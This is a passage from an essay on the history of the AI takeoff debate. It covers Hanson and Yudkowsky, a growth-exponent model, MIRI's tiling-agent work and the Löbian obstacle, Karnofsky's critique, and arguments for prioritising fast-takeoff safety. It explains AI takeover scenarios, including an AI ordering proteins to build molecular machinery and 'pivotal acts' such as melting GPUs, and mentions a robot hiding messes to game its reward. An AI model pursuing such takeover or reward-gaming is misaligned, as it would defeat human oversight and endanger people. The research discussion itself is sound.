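Yudkowsky also argued that the human design must be fairly simple. The genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and he thought at least 90 per cent of it was junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain, which made the brain a less complicated artifact than the Windows Vista operating system. From reading about what cognitive science already understood, he guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights, "definitely not one" and not a thousand. (An amateur transcript, *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, drops a "not" and has him saying that the brain probably does involve a thousand.)

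Readers of that transcript pointed out that DNA does nothing outside a cell, which contains information of its own. A larger problem is that the length of a set of instructions doesn't measure how hard they are to find. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain. The genome also doesn't include what a brain learns later. A newborn has all 750 megabytes but cannot do arithmetic. The figure is decent evidence that a short program could learn to be intelligent, but it doesn't show how much the program would have to learn or how long that would take.

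Hanson compared minds to New York. Anyone could draw a city with better-placed roads and subways, but few people would move to an empty one in the desert, because New York's value comes from the vast number of people there and the specific things they do. His best example from AI was EURISKO, Lenat's program that modified its own rules of thumb. Its improvement had slowed, and Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough. He went on to build Cyc, a huge store of everyday knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc was supposed to take off once it had enough knowledge, and "it totally didn't". Hanson conceded that Cyc still learned slowly, but suggested that it might need more content or a different kind.

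Hanson also claimed that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. Yudkowsky did not think that adding more "warm computers" would solve the problem. He wanted a few very bright researchers who had good methods and did not have to write progress reports.

A reader called luzr had raised a different possibility under *Hard Takeoff*. The code of a working AI might be quite short and already well optimized by its makers, while its mind consisted of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections, as in a neural network. Such an AI might gain little by rewriting its code. It might understand the learned part no better than people understand their own brains, and that part could grow more complicated faster than the AI's understanding of it improved. Luzr acknowledged that the AI might still build a better successor. But that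 is closer to ordinary research than to a program editing itself over a weekend, and it might require training each successor from scratch.

### Secrets and copied brains

Even a powerful new architecture would not put one team far ahead if rivals could copy it. Hanson argued that ideas leak in nearly every industry. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows that employees will leave and take its secrets, but it accepts this because it also learns from its neighbours. A team may have thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals probably have thirty that the team lacks, so its lead is small. If only one insight matters, it is more likely that a single team has it and the others don't.

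Yudkowsky answered that AI projects at the time looked more like separate species than like firms in an economy. Most wrote their own code and borrowed little from one another beyond published results. He said organizations can keep secrets if they are willing to do what secrecy requires, and gave the example of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service. His own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. When a questioner asked whether the team in the basement would release anything before it was ready to take over the world, he said they were "not planning to have any windows". The audience laughed, but the plan fits his theory, since a team that expects the leading team to decide everything has little reason to help its rivals.

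Hanson's argument is stronger against an AI project in a basement than against one run by a government. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, an online discussion of their live debate, a commenter noted that the United States tested a nuclear weapon four years before the Soviet Union did. Four years would be a very long lead in an intelligence explosion, and a state could afford thousands of researchers as well as the guards.

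The scenario that worried Hanson most came from his own forecast that the first machines to match people would be emulations. Engineers would scan a human brain in detail, model its cells and run the model on a computer. In 2008 he thought that current trends would make this possible in about two to six decades, sooner than programmers were likely to write a mind by hand. An emulation would avoid the problem of content because it would start with everything the scanned person knew.

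However, a brain emulation that is almost right produces nothing useful, while one that is right works as well as a person, and its owner can copy it. If computers were already cheap by then, the first successful team could run a huge number of copies at once. Hanson, the most prominent critic of a sudden local takeoff, accepted that this was a concrete case in which Yudkowsky's concerns would apply, even without self-rewriting code. He considered it fairly unlikely, because he expected computing to be the last part to become affordable. The danger would be greater if the last missing part were the model of the brain cells, since nobody could predict when a modeller would succeed.

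The motion at Jane Street was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, and the moderator reported many more undecided. Hanson said his "win" probably meant little because contrarians usually win such debates.

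The exchange also bears on why people prepared for a fast takeoff. Hanson gave the basement scenario less than a 1 per cent chance, but he told the audience that "somebody ought to be working on that chance" and was glad that Yudkowsky was. He complained that other disruptive futures, including emulations, might get too little attention because this one "looks so sexy". A 1 per cent chance may justify having a few researchers work on the scenario, but it's a much weaker reason for most of a field to do so.

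### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky tried to make the disagreement more exact in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), whose main quantity is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, then use the extra mental work these allow to find still better algorithms or design better computers. The return is how much ability it gains for what it invested, and the question is whether returns stay high enough for the process to continue.

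The philosopher David Chalmers had stated a similar condition, which he called the proportionality thesis: if a system becomes more intelligent by a certain amount, the systems it can design become more intelligent by the same amount. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether anything like this was true, and again used Fermi's nuclear pile to describe three possibilities. This time he added that he was not arguing by analogy.

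In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so returns may grow only as the logarithm of effort. Suppose an AI puts in 1,000 units of work and gets back the natural logarithm of that, about 6.908. If it adds this gain to its original effort and tries again, it gets 6.915, and a third attempt gives the same result to three decimal places. Then millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one, and it might not be worth building them.

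In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. The world economy already uses its discoveries to make more, which has produced roughly exponential growth. As AIs gradually take over more of the work, the growth rate rises, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

An "intelligence explosion" requires an AI to make large gains in ability that it can quickly use to make more. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI rewrites its own software or obtains more hardware from existing clusters, so it doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory. By the time these easy gains run out, it is intelligent enough to design proteins, order them by email from a laboratory, and use them to make molecular machinery. Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories could deliver in 72 hours.

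Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was again human evolution. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* had taken to become *Homo erectus*, so equal steps in brainpower don't seem to have needed exponentially more selection. This counts against the most pessimistic version of the fizzle, at least up to human level. It is much weaker evidence about progress beyond that level, and the effort evolution needed may differ greatly from what an engineer would need. Yudkowsky called his summary "incredibly oversimplified".

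He did not claim to have settled the matter. In the report, he asked others to write down explicit curves for the returns, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. This was an advance on the slogan "flatline or FOOM", which could not be tested as precisely.

### Bostrom's ratio and one exponent

Bostrom gave the best-known formula a year later, in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

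Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves the rate unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles. Beyond crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so optimization power grows as the AI improves. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

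A simple model makes this easier to see. Let *I* be the AI's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that the AI does all the work of improving itself, with an effort equal to *I*. If recalcitrance stays at 1, then *dI/dt = I*. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of *I*, the rate is *I* divided by √*I*, or *I*^0.5. If recalcitrance halves whenever *I* doubles, the rate is *I*². All three are cases of one equation:

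*dI/dt = I^a*

With *a* = 0.5, the solution is *t* = 2√*I* − 2, where *t* is in years. Intelligence reaches 2 after 0.83 years and 4 after 2 years, so the second doubling takes 1.17 years. With *a* = 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes 0.69 years. With *a* = 2, the solution is *t* = 1 − 1/*I*. Intelligence reaches 2 after 0.5 years and 4 after 0.75 years, and it grows without bound as *t* approaches 1 year.

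| Value of *a* | Years from 1 to 2 | Years from 2 to 4 | Years from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A machine would reach physical limits before it became infinitely intelligent, and the equation would stop applying. But if those limits are far above human ability, an AI with *a* = 2 could greatly surpass humans long before it reached them.

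Yudkowsky had used the case of *a* = 2 as a teenager, without the equation. Haggstrom quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 argument that if computing speed doubles every two years of work, and computers do the work, the next doubling will take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take four years in total. Haggstrom used to explain the intelligence explosion this way, but stopped because an intelligent listener could easily refute the argument and wrongly conclude that they had refuted the whole idea. By 2008 Yudkowsky had also abandoned the argument, and he expected the main gains to come from software.

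The exponent also affects whether a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose two projects share nothing, and the second starts 10 per cent behind the first. With *a* = 0.5, the gap shrinks to under 2 per cent after ten years. With *a* = 1, it stays at 10 per cent. With *a* = 2, the leader reaches an intelligence of 100 just before the end of the first year, when its rival has reached only about 8. Yudkowsky's picture of one project that wins everything fits an exponent well above 1. Hanson's leaks would weaken the effect at any exponent, since a rival that can copy the leader's improvements doesn't have to make them itself.

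Much of the dispute therefore depends on *a*, because small differences in it eventually produce very different outcomes. With exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, intelligence after one year stands at 2.59, 2.72 and 2.87. These values would be hard to tell apart with any real test, so someone who had watched the whole year could not say with confidence which path the AI was on. After ten years, the first AI has reached 1,024 and the second about 22,000, while the third's intelligence has become infinite.

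The model leaves out how fast the AI improves at the start. If the right-hand side is multiplied by 100, an AI with *a* = 1 doubles its intelligence every two and a half days. Even with *a* = 0.5, it would be four times as intelligent after about a week. So a takeoff can be fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last, as long as the early ones are quick enough. The model also assumes that the exponent stays fixed, but returns may fall once the easy improvements are gone.

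Nobody in 2008 or 2014 could measure any of this, because no AI could do AI research and so there was no series of improvements to fit a curve to. The nearest evidence came from narrow tasks, and it was mixed. In a discussion that Yudkowsky reports in *Hard Takeoff*, his colleague Michael Vassar observed that people seem to gain about the same amount in chess rank from each equal addition of study time, whereas a program that searches through possible moves has to multiply its search time for each similar gain. Yudkowsky explained that the champion Garry Kasparov had learned the game's regularities, while the computer Deep Blue searched move by move. If so, the returns depend on how a mind works, and nobody knew how the first general AI would work.

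There was also no agreed unit of intelligence, and the exponent depends on the unit. Chess ratings, for example, are roughly logarithmic, so a fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed amount. If an AI's odds double every year, they grow exponentially, but its rating rises by the same number of points each year. Two people using different units could therefore disagree about whether the same machine's intelligence was exploding. Researchers have since estimated the returns to AI research from data on real algorithms, but in 2014 each side had to choose a value based on its own view of history.

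## Safety research designed for self-rewriting AI, 2012–2017

While Yudkowsky was trying to estimate how fast an AI might improve itself, MIRI was also asking how an AI could improve itself without losing its original goals. From about 2006 to 2012, the institute had mainly built a community of people who took such dangers seriously. In 2013, it made mathematical research its main work.

MIRI had described the problem in 2010 with the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to. Most AIs should likewise want to keep their goals, provided they can correctly predict what a change to their code will do. But a self-improving AI might need to make a million changes in a row without a catastrophe. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the AI would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all. Testing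 can rarely show that a risk is even that low, so MIRI looked to mathematical proof.

### Trusting a smarter successor

MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), compares a military drone with an AI general that runs an entire war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general would be much harder because it has to invent strategies that nobody thought of beforehand.

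Like those engineers, an AI that designs a smarter AI cannot check its successor by working out what it would do in every situation, because a successor it could predict that fully would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. "Vingean reflection" is reasoning about such a successor in general terms, without predicting each of its actions.

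MIRI studied self-rewriting AI using imaginary agents that act only on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) admitted in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that such agents were unrealistic. They defended the approach partly because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, though a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. They also expected similar difficulties in systems that don't use proofs.

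In the simplest version, a parent AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The argument that this is safe would be that the successor will do only what it can prove to be safe, and whatever it can prove is true, so whatever it does will be safe. The problem comes from the premise that whatever the successor can prove is true.

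### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose the parent and the successor use the same proof system, *T*. To trust its successor, the parent has to accept, within *T*, that anything *T* can prove is true. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system that accepts this about itself can prove any statement, true or false.

To see why, let *P* be any statement, such as "deleting all my safety checks is safe".

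1. Write a sentence *L* that means "if *T* can prove *L*, then *P* is true". Kurt Gödel had shown how to write sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose *T* can prove *L*. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *T* can also prove that it can prove *L*. Together with *L* itself, this gives a proof of *P*. So if *T* can prove *L*, it can prove *P*, and *T* can carry out this whole argument itself.
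3. *T* accepts that whatever it can prove is true. Step 2 therefore becomes: if *T* can prove *L*, then *P* is true.
4. But that is exactly what *L* means, so *T* has now proved *L*.
5. Since *T* has proved *L*, it can prove that it has done so. By *L*, *P* follows.

The argument does not depend on what *P* means, so the AI could prove any statement this way, including that keeping its safety checks is safe or that 0 = 1. Its proofs would then be useless as a test of safety.

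*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains that a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of systems weaker than itself. An AI could therefore start with a strong proof system and give each successor a slightly weaker one. If the original had enough strength for ten such steps, the eleventh successor could not be approved in this way. Designers could allow more steps by starting with a much stronger system, but each rewrite would still reduce the mathematics the AI could trust.

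### What the tiling papers achieved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", AIs that can approve successors of the same design, as identical tiles repeat across a floor. *Vingean Reflection*, an online survey of the open problems, lists two solutions from the paper.

In one, called Marcello's Waterfall, an agent may trust itself so much that it never achieves its goal. Suppose its goal is to press a button at some point. It can prove that its successor will press the button, so it waits. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

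The other solution, model polymorphism, avoids the paradox. Roughly, an agent's proofs use a number, κ, of unspecified size. The agent shows that its successor will meet the goal for κ − 1 steps, and the successor treats that smaller number as its own κ. Every generation can therefore use the same written rule. Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar later implemented a version in HOL4, a proof-checking program.

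These results show that some forms of self-trust are possible despite the obstacle. Other ways around it had drawbacks. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests forbidding the successor to act, so that it can only help its parent prove theorems. For a machine rewriting its own code, this could mean leaving some parts of the code permanently off limits. That might be a sensible precaution, but it gives up some of the freedom that was supposed to make a seed AI so powerful.

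Paul Christiano proposed replacing certainty with probability. His system could have beliefs about its own probabilities with an error that was arbitrarily small but never zero. This weakened the paradox of self-reference, but Fallenstein and Soares reported that the procrastination paradox came back. That result gave some support to their guess that difficulties found with proofs would reappear elsewhere.

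The larger problem remained open. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) noted that the positive results covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as accepting any action that is good enough. Most theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that picks the action with the highest expected value. Twelve years after the original paper, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic tiling results for such agents.

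The work still has some influence on research into self-improving AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the premise that a system cannot fully certify its successor, and aims only for approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) cites the tiling papers as related work and argues that a similar failure can be avoided only by restricting the problem, for example to a finite set of proposed changes.

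It is less clear whether a practical AI would run into the obstacle. Programmers routinely prove useful facts about software, even though no method can do this for every program. An AI might also get by with tests and ordinary evidence, as human engineers usually do. When the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, one reviewer took MIRI to believe that whatever blocks a proof would also block a practical reasoner. MIRI replied that this did not quite capture its view. In the abstract in *New report* (2015), MIRI had claimed more modestly that real AIs were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but that proofs seemed to be the best formal model then available.

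### What depended on a fast takeoff

The tiling work assumed, following the seed-AI picture, that an AI would repeatedly design its own successors without people checking each one. The AI would have an explicit goal and would be able to read and reason about its own code. The people who built the first version could choose its basic design, but they might have no chance to correct a mistake later.

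None of the theorems involves speed. An AI that hands control to a smarter successor every ten years faces the same logical difficulty as one that does so every ten minutes. But with ten years between versions, people can examine the new one, test it, give it limited powers and replace it if it behaves badly, so the parent's proof matters much less. The proof also matters less if the AI is a large neural network, since a proof about its code would reveal little about what it has learned.

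The rest of the agenda depended less on a seed AI. Soares and Fallenstein listed 15 open problems: eight about how an AI should reason and make decisions, three about making it tolerate its builders' mistakes, and four about giving it good goals. Only two of the 15, Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle, were specifically about trusting successors. One of MIRI's six main reports on the agenda was about Vingean reflection. These counts suggest that self-rewriting AI was a minor part of the agenda, at least as an explicit subject, though they reflect MIRI's published priorities rather than the hours it spent on each.

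Several of the agenda's other problems would also arise in a gradual takeoff. One is how to make an AI that lets people shut it down but has no reason to cause or prevent the shutdown. Another is that an AI could learn the wrong goal from its examples, a danger Yudkowsky had illustrated with smiling faces. The agenda includes the question of how such a system could notice that its examples fit more than one goal and then ask its operators which they meant. A gradually improving language model could need this ability too.

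The seed-AI picture influenced the method more. MIRI wanted the theory of a safe mind before anybody built a powerful one. Its agenda uses chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could, in principle, search the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand the full search know what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to provide the same kind of foundation for general intelligence.

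The research agenda acknowledged that practice often comes before theory, and that even "systems built from poorly understood heuristics" might reach superintelligence, but it called it unlikely that anyone could then align such a system with human interests. So it didn't assume that every AI project would use a transparent design. But its benefits depended on somebody using the theory, and a small team starting from scratch could do that far more easily than a company that had already spent billions on another method.

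Soares and Fallenstein said the work should help whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. That claim addresses when such AI arrives, but not how fast takeoff is. Whatever the date, the theory may be worth much less if people can learn from a long series of weaker systems. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended giving priority to the harder case of a fast takeoff, even for people who thought it unlikely.

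### Karnofsky's objection

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had raised this problem in May 2012 when explaining why he did not recommend donating to the institute. One of his objections was that the institute's scenario was much more specific than it first appeared, because its theory of Friendly AI would matter only if powerful AI arrived in a sudden jump, before more limited programs had transformed the world or made the theory obsolete. Karnofsky thought such a jump was unlikely and said nobody seemed to have publicly argued that it was likely.

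A scenario with several necessary parts can be improbable even if each part is plausible. For example, if four independent conditions each have a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 24 per cent.

Karnofsky suggested that people might build "tool" AI instead. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. More powerful tools could likewise propose plans and leave the decisions to people. They might also help researchers understand the dangers of general AI far better than anyone could in 2012.

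Yudkowsky replied in June, mainly to the suggestion about tools. He argued that Google Maps has a simple standard for a good route, but a program that made plans for the whole world would need to judge which outcomes people want and which side effects to warn them about. Its makers would still face much of the Friendly AI problem. This is a good reason not to assume that tools are safe, but it doesn't show that AI would arrive suddenly.

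Karnofsky was a little unfair in saying that nobody had argued for a sudden jump. Yudkowsky had done so in a 2008 chapter, and MIRI in a 2010 paper. MIRI argued that if software was the main missing piece, cheap computers might already be plentiful by the time someone found it, and the AI could then run as many fast copies. But MIRI also acknowledged that improvements might get harder to find, and it gave no probability for a sudden explosion. Karnofsky was right that MIRI had not shown a jump to be likely.

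The 2014 agenda also addressed the possibility that AI tools would do much of the safety research. Soares and Fallenstein expected AIs to take over more and more work in computer science, so they chose problems they thought people could not safely delegate. For instance, it would be foolish to have an AI design a system that prevents deception if that AI had a motive to deceive its programmers. This only partly answers Karnofsky, because the tools he had in mind might be too limited to have such motives and still be very useful to researchers.

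### Who was going to build it?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, had argued against MIRI's strategy since 2004. In 2025 he wrote in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that MIRI's plan around 2013 was to build a "world-altering" Friendly AI. He had first written that the AI was meant to "take over the world" to reduce the risk of human extinction, but changed the wording after others objected.

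Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Dai posted, doubted that this had been MIRI's main plan. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade. As he understood it, they were trying to make technical progress, create a public field of research and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever was going to build a very powerful AI anyway.

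Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled discussions of "pivotal acts", single interventions large enough to end the danger from other AI projects. One example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI. When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars instead, she was told that the act had to be much bigger. But she said it was unclear to what extent MIRI intended to carry out such an act itself.

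Some of the disagreement is about dates. Dai was mainly describing the years up to 2013, while Habryka knew MIRI's researchers from about 2015. There is strong evidence that MIRI intended to build a Friendly AI itself in the earlier period. In a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was to work out how to build one and then "go and actually build one". He added, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." After rereading old discussions, Habryka became more convinced that people had seriously argued for simply building it. Another participant thought that around 2016 MIRI deliberately replaced this aim with that of a more limited AI that would stabilise the world. It is much less clear who was supposed to build the AI in these later years.

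Expectations about takeoff affected how practical either plan seemed. Taylor recalled that MIRI's researchers expected a much larger jump than Christiano did. After a jump that large, an AI whose developers had given up much of its efficiency for safety could still outperform every rival. In a gradual takeoff, several companies would have systems of similar ability, and a project that gave up that much efficiency would probably fall behind.

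Dai thought the plan would have been bad even if aligning an AI had turned out to be easy, because a small, secretive team could not have been confident that it had found every hidden danger. He pointed out that cryptographers have published security proofs, only for someone to discover years later that an assumption was false. Those researchers had the whole field checking their work, whereas MIRI's plan required speed and secrecy. Byrnes answered that a large international project would probably have many of the same faults, and that somebody would eventually build such an AI anyway. These points may excuse the choice of plan, but they don't give any more reason to trust a small team's proof.

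### The turn to machine learning

By 2016 neural networks were improving quickly, and more safety researchers had begun to study the kind of AI that companies were building. In June, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described five problems, using a cleaning robot as its running example rather than a self-improving superintelligence. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer, or cover up a mess because its reward depended on seeing no mess. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or learn to clean offices and then behave dangerously in a factory. The fifth problem was how people could supervise the robot when they didn't have time to check everything it did.

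Amodei and his colleagues argued that researchers could discuss accidents usefully without invoking extreme scenarios. None of their five problems requires a fast takeoff, and researchers could start experiments on all of them immediately. They could test whether a proposed solution worked on a real system, which the tiling work mostly didn't allow. But a method that stops a robot from breaking vases may not work on an AI that understands the method and tries to get around it.

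MIRI had announced its own machine-learning programme in May. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, about half of its research team, were to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. In July they and Yudkowsky published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an agenda of eight topics that included getting an AI to notice when its training examples are ambiguous, limiting its side effects, and stopping it from pursuing a goal to extremes. Several of the eight topics came from the 2014 agenda, but the new one started from an AI that learned from data by methods like those already in use.

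Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year, despite strong reservations about its research. In 2017 the institute turned away from machine learning and moved its main effort to an engineering-heavy search for new foundations for AI, much of which it kept confidential.

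## The argument for preparing for fast takeoff even if it is unlikely

Karnofsky doubted the value of MIRI's research partly because he thought a sudden jump in AI was unlikely. In 2014 two Oxford researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, argued that someone who agreed with him about the odds could still choose to work on the sudden case. Their argument depended on how many other people would be helping, whereas a similar argument Yudkowsky made in 2006, using the analogy of a bridge built for trucks, depended on fast takeoff being the harder technical problem.

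They defined a fast takeoff as one that takes days, weeks or months, and a slow takeoff as one that takes years or decades. They expected the danger to become obvious in a slow takeoff, and safety work to get at least as much public support as work on climate change. That might bring "perhaps hundreds of times" as much safety work as people had done before. Researchers would also know what sort of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. In a fast takeoff, hardly any of this help would arrive in time. The outcome would depend on work already finished, and one more researcher in 2014 would have contributed a much larger share of that work than in a slow takeoff.

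So they thought technical research should generally focus on fast takeoff. But they warned against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing an overall strategy, because a strategy can change how likely a fast takeoff is. Suppose things go well in 50 per cent of fast takeoffs and 80 per cent of slow ones, and a policy would cut the chance of a fast takeoff from 20 per cent to 10. The policy would raise the overall chance of a good outcome from 74 per cent to 77, but someone who assumed a fast takeoff was certain would see no benefit in it.

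Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of AI modelled on the brain. Some people in AI safety had argued against building it because it would probably be harder to understand and control than an AI with a clear internal design. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be bad at rewriting itself quickly, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was so much better that people should perhaps prefer the brain-like design. The same reply applies to Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody could see how neural networks reached their decisions. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also worried that publicity about the power of self-improvement might encourage somebody to build a self-improving AI.

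They wrote that people in AI safety had already "internalised" the case for working on fast takeoff, but this doesn't show that researchers chose the subject for that reason.

### Probability times marginal effect

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, wrote the reasoning down as a formula. He was comparing AI that arrives soon with AI that arrives later, but the formula works equally well for fast and gradual takeoffs:

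value of extra work on a scenario = probability of the scenario × marginal effect of the work there

The marginal effect is how much one extra unit of work raises the chance of solving the problem in a given scenario. Cotton-Barratt assumed this effect is inversely proportional to all the work the problem will ever receive in that scenario, so if the total is ten times as large, an extra unit makes a tenth of the difference.

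Suppose the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.2 and that of a gradual one is 0.8, and that the total amount of safety work is 1 unit if takeoff is fast and 100 units if it is gradual. If the value of extra work on each case is its probability divided by the total work, extra work is worth 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2 on the fast case and 0.8 ÷ 100 = 0.008 on the gradual case. Extra work on the fast case is therefore worth 25 times as much, even though a fast takeoff is only a quarter as likely. If a gradual takeoff brings just 4 times as much work as a fast one, extra work on the gradual case is worth 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2, the same as on the fast case.

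Preparing for fast takeoff is the better use of effort if the ratio of total work in a slow takeoff to that in a fast one is greater than the odds against a fast takeoff. Someone who gives fast takeoff a 1 per cent chance faces odds of 99 to 1, so even a hundredfold difference in work makes the two options only about equal. Hanson gave the basement scenario an even lower probability, so he could have accepted this argument and still wanted more attention for other futures.

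### Do returns diminish that way?

The assumption about marginal effects comes from ignorance about how hard the problem is. As *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains, someone who can't estimate the difficulty even to within a factor of ten should expect each doubling of effort to be about equally likely to bring success. If the problem needs at least *x* and at most *y* units of work, the chance of having solved it after *z* units is

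ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

and one more unit adds about 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)).

Suppose that making superintelligence safe will take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years raises the chance of success by about 7.5 percentage points. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it by the same amount but takes a hundred times as much work. One extra researcher-year has about a 1 in 9,200 chance of making the difference after the first 1,000, and about a 1 in 920,000 chance after the first 100,000.

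*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that a wider range of possible difficulties makes any one contribution less likely to be decisive. If the upper limit were 100 million researcher-years, each doubling would add only 5 points. The wider range makes safety work less valuable in both kinds of takeoff, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

The comparison depends much more on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that his assumption was doing "quite a bit of work". The table keeps the probabilities at 0.2 and 0.8 and changes only how quickly the marginal effect falls.

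| Marginal effect at total work *x* | Result if gradual takeoff brings 100 times the work | Ratio of work at which they tie |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Gradual wins 4 to 1 | None |
| Proportional to 1/√*x* | Fast wins 2.5 to 1 | 16 |
| Proportional to 1/*x* | Fast wins 25 to 1 | 4 |
| Proportional to 1/*x*² | Fast wins 2,500 to 1 | 2 |

Some evidence supports the third row. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt cites data on drug approvals, the falling cost of manufactured goods as firms gain experience, and past progress in research. But he was describing fields that contain many separate problems, where people can solve the easy ones first. AI safety may be more like a single problem that is useless to half-solve. If so, the case depends mainly on the argument from ignorance.

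That argument fails if solving the problem takes a large minimum amount of work. Suppose it needs at least 10,000 researcher-years, and a fast takeoff leaves time for only 1,000. Then an extra researcher-year helps only if takeoff is gradual. A reader of the 2014 essay asked whether its conclusion depended on how hard alignment would be in each kind of takeoff. The reply was that this should change the answer only modestly, because none of the arguments about difficulty seemed very robust. This is reasonable for someone with no firm view about the difficulty. But MIRI thought that safe AI probably required a deep new theory of intelligence, and the more work such a theory needs, the less sense it makes to bet on the scenario with the least time to develop it.

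### Early work that leads to more work

The formula also assumes that an early researcher's work has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt called this assumption "particularly questionable" and made a second model in which early work leads others to do more. In that model, if somebody increases the total work done so far by 1 per cent, the total will always be 1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

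He applied both models to AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") and AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("later"), using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that the soon scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later scenario would receive 10 times as much work in total. The first model multiplies these numbers, so work on the soon scenario is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later one. The second model replaces the last two numbers with the ratio of work already done, and they estimated that the later scenario had received 3 times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable.

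Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere in between, and tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to AI arriving soon. His colleagues' estimates of the ratio of total work alone ranged from 1.4 to 30, and replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the result.

The second model also reverses the result of the worked example for takeoff speed. If 1 per cent more early work always leads to 1 per cent more total work, it helps equally in both kinds of takeoff, so preparing for gradual takeoff, which is four times as likely, is worth four times as much. If total work is a hundred times greater in a gradual takeoff than in a fast one, preparing for either is equally valuable when each early researcher-year eventually produces 25 researcher-years in the gradual case, counting the original one.

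In July 2014, Ord wrote in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that an hour spent building a movement could very well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. But he found it quite plausible that specialised research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as research done later, since researchers might pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or solve something that others would have solved anyway. He called this problem nearsightedness. For the next decade, he recommended more work on choosing priorities, gaining skills and recruiting people, with most of the research on specific dangers coming afterwards. He made an exception for research that would show whether a danger was real or give the field academic credibility.

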